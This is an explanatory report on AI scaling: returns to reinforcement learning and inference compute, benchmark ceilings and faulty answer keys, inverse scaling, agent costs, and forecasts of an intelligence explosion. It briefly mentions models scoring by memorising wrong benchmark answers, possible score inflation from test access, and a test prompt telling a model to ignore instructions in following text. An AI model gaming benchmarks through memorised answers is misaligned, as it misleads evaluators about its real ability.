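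A straight line can't continue forever, because no model can answer more than 100% of questions correctly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how long the straight line would hold by training two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some programming problems. The straight line and the S-curve fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off, as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas forecast mathematics scores better than programming and planning scores.

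Evidence from a larger developer is more limited. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. That trend alone can't show whether scores would level off soon after the last reported step or much later.

### More attempts

The simplest way to spend inference compute is to ask the same question repeatedly. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

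1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, sixteen attempts give a 56% chance of at least one correct answer, and a hundred give more than 99%. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Repeated attempts are very useful for a computer program or a formal proof, where the developer can test every attempt and keep one that works. Without such a check, somebody still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones.

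RL can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages 45.5% on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first probability to 100% and lowers the second to zero, its single-attempt average rises to 50%, but it can no longer solve the second problem however many attempts it gets.

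Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics, where RL raised scores for single attempts but lowered them for 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score for 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL hardly improved the score for sixteen attempts except in the smallest model, and more pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

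Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches new ways of reasoning or makes a model choose its best existing ones more often. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from a model before and after RL. The average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the later answers used an approach absent from the earlier ones. The original model might have used those approaches in a larger sample, so the result doesn't prove that they were new.

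### Longer reasoning and its reversals

A model can also use extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much this contributed to the gains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote and compared them with the score of an earlier model, which he assumed was its starting point. He attributed the difference in scores at the same length to RL alone, and the rest of the improvement to writing more.

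| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult school mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock mathematics contest | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had divided the gain about equally, by comparing the earlier model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then the newer model's answers were about twice as long. His own division can also mislead, because the earlier model had not learned to use such long reasoning. Both parts of the gain required RL, but the part from longer reasoning costs money each time someone uses the model. On the mathematics test, longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens.

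On some tasks, more reasoning makes the answers worse. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) designed simple questions with distracting details. One says that someone has an apple and an orange, gives a probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits the person has. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to let the irrelevant probability affect the answer. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led them to rely on habits that had little to do with grades. Giving the models examples with correct answers largely fixed the second problem. The researchers chose tasks likely to cause trouble, so their results show that extra reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

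AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, can cost much more to run than a model answering a single question. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually levels off as models use more tokens, for every generation of models it examined. Models trained with more compute score higher at every inference budget, and making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. However, METR (2026) notes that many scores rise roughly with the logarithm of spending and that some may never level off.

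Spending more on an AI agent can bring a poor return even when its score keeps rising. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures how much a user can spend on an agent before a person would be the cheaper way to make further progress. One of the first tests was a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but says the newest models could improve on them.

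### What the gains cost

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that further large increases in RL compute will soon be impractical. Most future gains from this approach would then have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% with RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

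Later models fitted the same pattern. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, though OpenAI has not said how much it used.

RL was still good value at first because it cost so little compared with pretraining. If RL adds 1% to the cost of training, spending ten times as much on it raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this level of RL spending in July 2025. In November 2025 Ord expected that increasing RL by 10 or 100 times would bring another jump or two, and that cheap gains from RL would then end.

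Ord also combines this evidence with earlier estimates of the trade-off between training and inference. He concludes that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute. He reached that figure by multiplying several rough estimates, so it is much less reliable than the comparison within OpenAI's charts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that even this comparison relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with the best recipe as with a common older method. If OpenAI doubled its own slope, the gain that Ord estimates would take 10,000 times as much compute would take only 100 times as much.

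The cost of longer reasoning also falls after a capability first appears. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a result that first required a 100-fold increase in spending would be available for the original amount in two to three years. But the estimate comes from benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well, so costs in practical work may fall more slowly.

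In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's charts show agents completing longer and longer tasks but leave out what the work costs. If the cost grows faster than the length of the tasks, an agent might be able to do a week's work but cost more than a person would.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that AI bills can rise either because agents do larger tasks or because they use more compute on the same task. Suppose an agent costs $3 to do a job for which a person would charge $100, and a later agent costs $30 to do a job for which a person would charge $1,000. The bill is ten times as large, but it is still 3% of the human price. Developers can repeat that kind of progress without making AI more expensive relative to human labor. If the later agent instead cost $30 to do the $100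 job, the bill would rise to 30% of the human price, and AI would lose some of its price advantage.

Redwood Research has also published an analysis of costs on METR's tasks that supports this reply. Successful attempts by leading models cost roughly 3% as much as human work on tasks near the longest each model could complete half the time, and that percentage showed no upward trend. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than a thirty-second of the human price, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. The one-to-two-hour tasks that GPT-5 completed typically cost $1.29 each, whereas Ord's method would have allowed more than $10. His method includes the money needed for much longer tasks, then divides it by a shorter typical task length.

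The analysis has its own bias, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Counting failures raised the cost of early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but not of most others. The prices are also estimates from token counts, and they don't show whether customers' payments will cover the cost of training. But Redwood Research has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether agents' recent progress came from spending a growing share of what a person would cost.

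Ord's worry is more plausible for users who push an agent beyond the tasks it does efficiently. Redwood Research guesses that in fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of a task beyond that point might take eight times as much inference compute. The human price would only double, so the agent's cost relative to a human's would quadruple. An agent that started at 3% of the human price would cost as much as a human on tasks about six times as long.

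### No visible ceiling at the frontier

The best public evidence on RL at a leading company is still OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3. As compute increased 10,000-fold, the score on a mathematics contest rose from about 26% to 88%, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Scores had little room left to rise by then, so the curve can't show how much more RL could have improved the model on harder problems.

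Later events allow a rough check of Ord's forecast. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. If each step did increase RL tenfold, continuing at that pace would have used up the remaining hundredfold increase by spring 2026. OpenAI's scores on capability indexes stayed on their earlier trend later in 2026. This is evidence against an abrupt end to progress, but gains from RL could still have weakened, with better pretraining in the same months making up the difference.

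Researchers have measured ceilings only for particular small models, training methods and sets of problems. No public result shows one for the leading models. Their gains from RL and longer reasoning do diminish, since each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again, but this has been true from the start.

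## Benchmarks that stop rising

Every benchmark has a maximum score, including the mathematics contest on which o3 scored 88%, but the ability being tested can keep growing. Scores that level off near the maximum can therefore look like a breakdown in returns even when models are still improving.

### Equal improvements, shrinking gains

Suppose each new generation of a model doubles the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

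| Generation | Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 13 |
| 4 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 9 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 5 |

The model improves by the same factor each time, but its score gain shrinks from 17 points to 5. The last step still nearly halves the number of mistakes. Epoch AI points out that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. The first improvement more than doubles the odds of a correct answer, while the second raises them by about a fifth.

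Gains are small at the bottom of the scale too. A model with odds of 1 to 64 scores 1.5%, and doubling its odds adds only another 1.5 points. Steady improvement therefore produces an S-shaped curve, and the steep middle can look like acceleration.

Gains near the top of a benchmark are harder to distinguish from chance. If two models each answer a random sample of questions, the difference between scores of 50% and 67% reaches two standard errors with about 70 questions per model. The difference between 94% and 97% takes more than 400, although both steps roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

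### Wrong answer keys

Many tests also have a ceiling below 100%, because some of their official answers are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct. Others have two right answers or none, or refer to an equation in a textbook that the model can't see. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions contained errors.

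If models lost the point on every faulty question, the highest possible score on MMLU would be about 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 93%. But models can score above that limit, because they can guess the official answer to a faulty question or, when two answers are right, pick the one that earns the point. In virology, the same calculation gives a limit of 43%, yet the leading models of 2024 scored 55% to 60%. When the faulty virology questions were excluded, they scored 86% to 93%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first.

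A model can also earn points by memorising wrong answers that appeared in its training text. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. The last few points on an old test may therefore reflect memorisation rather than ability.

### A hundred-billion-dollar image classifier

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) forecast a costly plateau. The researchers collected results from 1,058 papers, many of them on ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph. They fitted curves relating error rates to compute and extended them to lower error rates.

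| ImageNet error rate | Compute, power-law fit (FLOP) | Cost, power-law fit | Cost, exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10^23 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | 10^28 | $100 billion | $10^19 |
| 1% | 10^37 | $10^20 | $10^112 |

Both curves fitted the past data about equally well, but the costs they project for a 5% error rate differ by a factor of 100 million, so the dollar figures were never reliable. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend that much, and argued that deep learning could not reach these targets "along current trends" without far more efficient methods.

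On ImageNet itself, the forecast has been fairly accurate. The best models had an error rate of 8.5% in late 2024 and were improving more slowly than before, according to R&D World's summary of Stanford's AI Index. The power-law fit implies that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 8.5% takes roughly 70 times as much compute. The 2020 paper also estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of nearly 30 by late 2024.

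The forecast wrongly assumed that methods and hardware prices would stay as they were in 2020. At the 2024 rental price that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, 10^28 FLOP would cost a little over $10 billion, about a tenth of the forecast cost. GPT-6 Astra has already used nearly a tenth of that compute. Developers raised the money for language models, though not for classifying photographs, so the paper's broader warning that compute would soon constrain deep learning came too early.

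Its premise that progress depends on compute has held up better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* and found that higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance differences among the leading ones.

The fitted power law also allowed the error rate to keep falling toward zero. But if 2% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that names every object correctly still has an error rate of about 2%, so better object recognition can't bring it down to 1%.

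### A trillion dollars for 90%

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar forecast for programming. OpenAI had published a curve showing how often models of different sizes solved problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Lohn converted the compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. A $10 million model would write a working program about 65% of the time and a $100 million model about 75%. A $1 billion model would reach only about 80%, and a $1 trillion model about 90%.

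When the brief came out, a system built on GPT-4 had already set a record of 94.4% by making better use of the existing model. By Lohn's curve, reaching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Lohn noted this and concluded that ingenuity could outperform large investments.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's curve covered only 23 of the problems, while the record covered the whole set. But GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole set and about 74% on the curve, so the record probably came from a harder test.

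Lohn's extrapolation assumed that only training compute would change, not how developers trained or used the models. That assumption failed almost immediately, and by 2025 OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 99%.

The way developers run a model can still change its score a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model on a test of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. When the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. From the first result alone, a reader might have thought the model needed much more training.

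### Tasks on which bigger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022 researchers offered up to $250,000 for examples of such tasks through the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 99 entries. The organisers tested them on several families of models, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

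The winning tasks were easy for people. The organisers suggested four reasons why larger models did worse.

| Suggested cause | Example of a task | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" | Writing "priors" |
| The model imitates faulty patterns in its training text | Given "if P then Q" and "not Q", infer "not P" | Failing to draw the valid conclusion |
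| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a familiar question after someone has added "not" | Answering the original question |
| The examples are correct but misleading | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet paid off | Judging the bet by its outcome |

Errors in the answer keys could have produced the same pattern. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in the key to a simple quiz, better models would score lower. The organisers therefore had people check samples from every winning task, and the checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

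*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

One tentative explanation for scores that fall and then rise as models grow is that medium-sized models are good enough to fall for a distraction but not good enough to ignore it. For example, on yes-or-no questions with an added "not", a small model that can't answer the questions guesses and scores 50%. A medium-sized model can answer the original questions but overlooks the "not", so it might score 20%. A large model that takes the "not" into account might score 90%.

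PaLM's actual recovery was less impressive. On the questions with an added "not", even the best version scored close to chance, and on several other tasks the largest version did no better than the smallest. Changing the prompt helped more. A single solved example stopped the decline on all four remaining tasks. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, models of every size scored almost perfectly on the "if P then Q" task.

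McKenzie and colleagues also found a task on which performance improved with model size at first and then got worse. The prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed. Extrapolating from small models can therefore give the wrong direction of change in larger ones, as well as the wrong speed.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

In 14 months, AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it. Epoch AI released these 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often condensing several weeks of work into a problem whose answer a computer could check. At first, the models had together solved three, relying on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

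| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was quite close to his own, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

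The jump from 38% to 83% partly reflects a change in the test. A review completed in June 2026 led Epoch AI to correct 12 of the 50 problems and remove 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If models could not score on those 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would equal about 61% on the 31 sound problems. This assumption is extreme, because some faulty problems may still have had usable answers.

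OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the original test's 48 private problems, which could have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

By September 2026 the score on the test had reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, so a better model could solve only one more. Yet AI systems kept solving harder problems elsewhere. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in recent months by AI or with a lot of help from it, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

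By contrast, Epoch AI's newer test is too hard for most of the systems tested. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Scores have plenty of room to rise, but they don't yet show which of those four systems is best at mathematics.

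### Indexes that combine many tests

One way to follow progress beyond the life of a single test is to link many tests together. If one group of models has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another group has taken the medium test and a hard one, the shared test makes it possible to compare all of them. Epoch AI describes its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The central formula is

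score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates models of similar capability. A computer estimates all three from a large table of results. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, C rises by 0.69 each time the odds of a correct answer double, so scores of 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% correspond to equally spaced values of C.

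But scores on Epoch AI's index have no natural unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. It could have chosen 0 and 1 instead, so calling GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not meaningful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. Without a unit like this, Epoch AI can combine many more kinds of test, but the scores are harder to interpret.

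The spacing between models depends on assumptions. The formula gives every test the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A different curve could put two models closer together or further apart without changing their order, even with the same scores. The choice of tests also matters, because researchers tend to build new ones that separate current models.

This weakens some claims about acceleration. The claim that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in 2024 depends on a point representing the same amount of progress before and after that date. The index is more reliable for showing that newer models are better than for showing how much faster they improved.

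### Telling a full test from a real loss of returns

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are statistically similar and close to the highest possible score. It calls a test stagnated when those scores are similar but well below the maximum. Stagnation may come from a limit in the models, but also from noise or faulty questions.

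To measure how tightly scores bunch together, they use

S = e^(−R²), with R = (s1 − s5)/SE

Here s1 and s5 are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the models are nearly tied. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the formula adjusts for test size. It treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20, the square root of 400, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 85%, S is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, S is 0.01. The formula also ignores how close scores are to the test's ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get the same high value as five tied at 95%.

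A better check is to have experts examine the remaining mistakes. If most come from faulty questions, the test is no longer useful. Faulty questions can also make scores plateau at a much lower level. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified programming tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

If the questions are sound, researchers should give the same models a harder test of the same skill. If the models' scores differ clearly on it, the old test was failing to measure their progress. Researchers should also let the models reason for longer and use suitable tools, since GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

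A real loss of returns would show up as a series of models, each trained the same way but with much more compute than the last, whose scores on sound questions stopped rising well below the maximum. If the models' loss on unseen text kept falling, better prediction would have stopped improving the skill being tested. Even then, the stall might be temporary. On six of the inverse-scaling tasks, scores that had been falling as compute increased began to rise with about five times as much compute.

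## What the breakdowns imply for forecasts of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one. Others expect that research to run short of easy ideas or chips first. They disagree about the returns to research effort once AI supplies most of it.

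### When AI does the research

Many forecasts build on the compute-centric framework that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. It measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers raise efficiency by finding better methods, but each gain is harder to find than the last. As AI improves, it does more of this research.

Forecasters describe the difficulty with a parameter, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. So

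time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last one, so twice as many researchers finish it in 11% less time. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work, so twice as many researchers need 35% more time. The table is based on a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
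|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 28% less | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% more | 27 years |

Above r = 1, progress keeps speeding up, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. But r has to fall at some point, because at r = 1.2 infinitely many doublings would take only about four and a half years. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If researchers get in each other's way, progress speeds up or slows down less with each doubling, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

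### How well anyone knows r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho were more guarded in a 2024 survey. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), they found that r could be above the threshold, but the evidence was imperfect and mixed.

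The first difficulty is measuring efficiency. Over a long period of steady growth, r is roughly the number of efficiency doublings per year divided by the number of doublings in research effort. Ord cites an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings. Patel and Han's small experiments gave a 1.9-fold gain, or 0.93 doublings. If research effort doubled every year, an assumption made here only for illustration, r would be 1.58 on the first estimate and 0.93 on the second, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

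The true uncertainty is probably wider than that. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some efficiency estimates nearly tenfold. It adds that most of the efficiency gain may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

If a new method saves little compute in a small run and a lot in a large one, then part of the measured gain came from making runs larger. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part, so an r estimated from years of rapidly growing compute would be too high for them.

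### When experiments run short

Researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists express this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, effective research effort is

F = (g × K^s + (1 − g) × L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

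K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI), and g is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^g × L^(1 − g). In the next table, both inputs have equal weight, compute stays at 1 and labour increases.

| Labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

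With σ = 0.5, research effort can't exceed twice its starting level, even with unlimited labour, because researchers have too little compute to test their ideas. Any σ below 1 imposes a cap. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as efficiency rises, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies can easily replace people with compute, compute per employee should rise by a larger percentage than the ratio of wages to compute prices. It did, and the resulting estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes and leave an intelligence explosion possible.

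As the best models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them, so the relevant input may be the number of near-full-scale experiments a company can run. Another estimate of σ used this assumption. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, and the resulting estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

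The two versions give opposite answers from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

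The favourable estimate is also less robust than the paper suggests. The paper describes its checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. In practice, being that slightly below 1 would hardly matter at first. With equal weights, the cap is about 325 times the starting level at 0.89, compared with only twice the starting level at 0.5.

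The history of scaling laws helps us judge which version is closer to the truth, because it shows how far we can trust small experiments. OpenAI's scaling laws misled developers in 2020, but two years later DeepMind's correctly predicted that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher. Well-designed small experiments can evidently replace large ones, though it took two large training runs to confirm DeepMind's prediction. The truth therefore lies somewhere between the two versions, possibly at different points for different kinds of research. Choosing training text by trial and error on small models takes little compute per idea, whereas finding out whether a design stays stable at full size may require a full-size run.

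A middle case shows how much even a moderate need for experiments changes the forecast. Tadepalli's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, has σ = 1 and therefore no cap. But with compute fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 1.46. At r = 1.2 the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work, so it takes 22% longer than the last, where it would have taken 11% less time if labour were all that counted. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.82, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. (This treats their estimates as returns to labour and compute together. If they describe returns to labour alone, the bar is lower.)

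Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three other shortages that could weaken the loop: human labour for the parts of research AI can't do, compute to run the AI researchers, and compute to train the improved models. For example, if a researcher spends a tenth of the working day on tasks AI can't do, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly.

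*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Better efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do. Only better capability shrinks the share of tasks that humans alone can do, and so moves the limit those tasks set. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to judge whether those shortages would stop an explosion that automation made possible.

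Researchers could test the compute bottleneck directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they achieve. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for settling the question experimentally, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials.

### Anthropic's acceleration

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where AI already does much of the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

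Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The figure also depends on the choice of index. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

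METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

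For overall progress to double, AI must speed up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
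- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- After months of faster progress, the easy improvements have gone, so the figure today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, stresses that ten times the speed is worth far more than ten times the staff. A tenfold speed-up would be like each researcher doing ten days of work in one calendar day.

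Other evidence suggests a speed-up, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that AI coding tools alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants tried to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 made in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment used only one task, which is easy to score, and no participants worked without AI.

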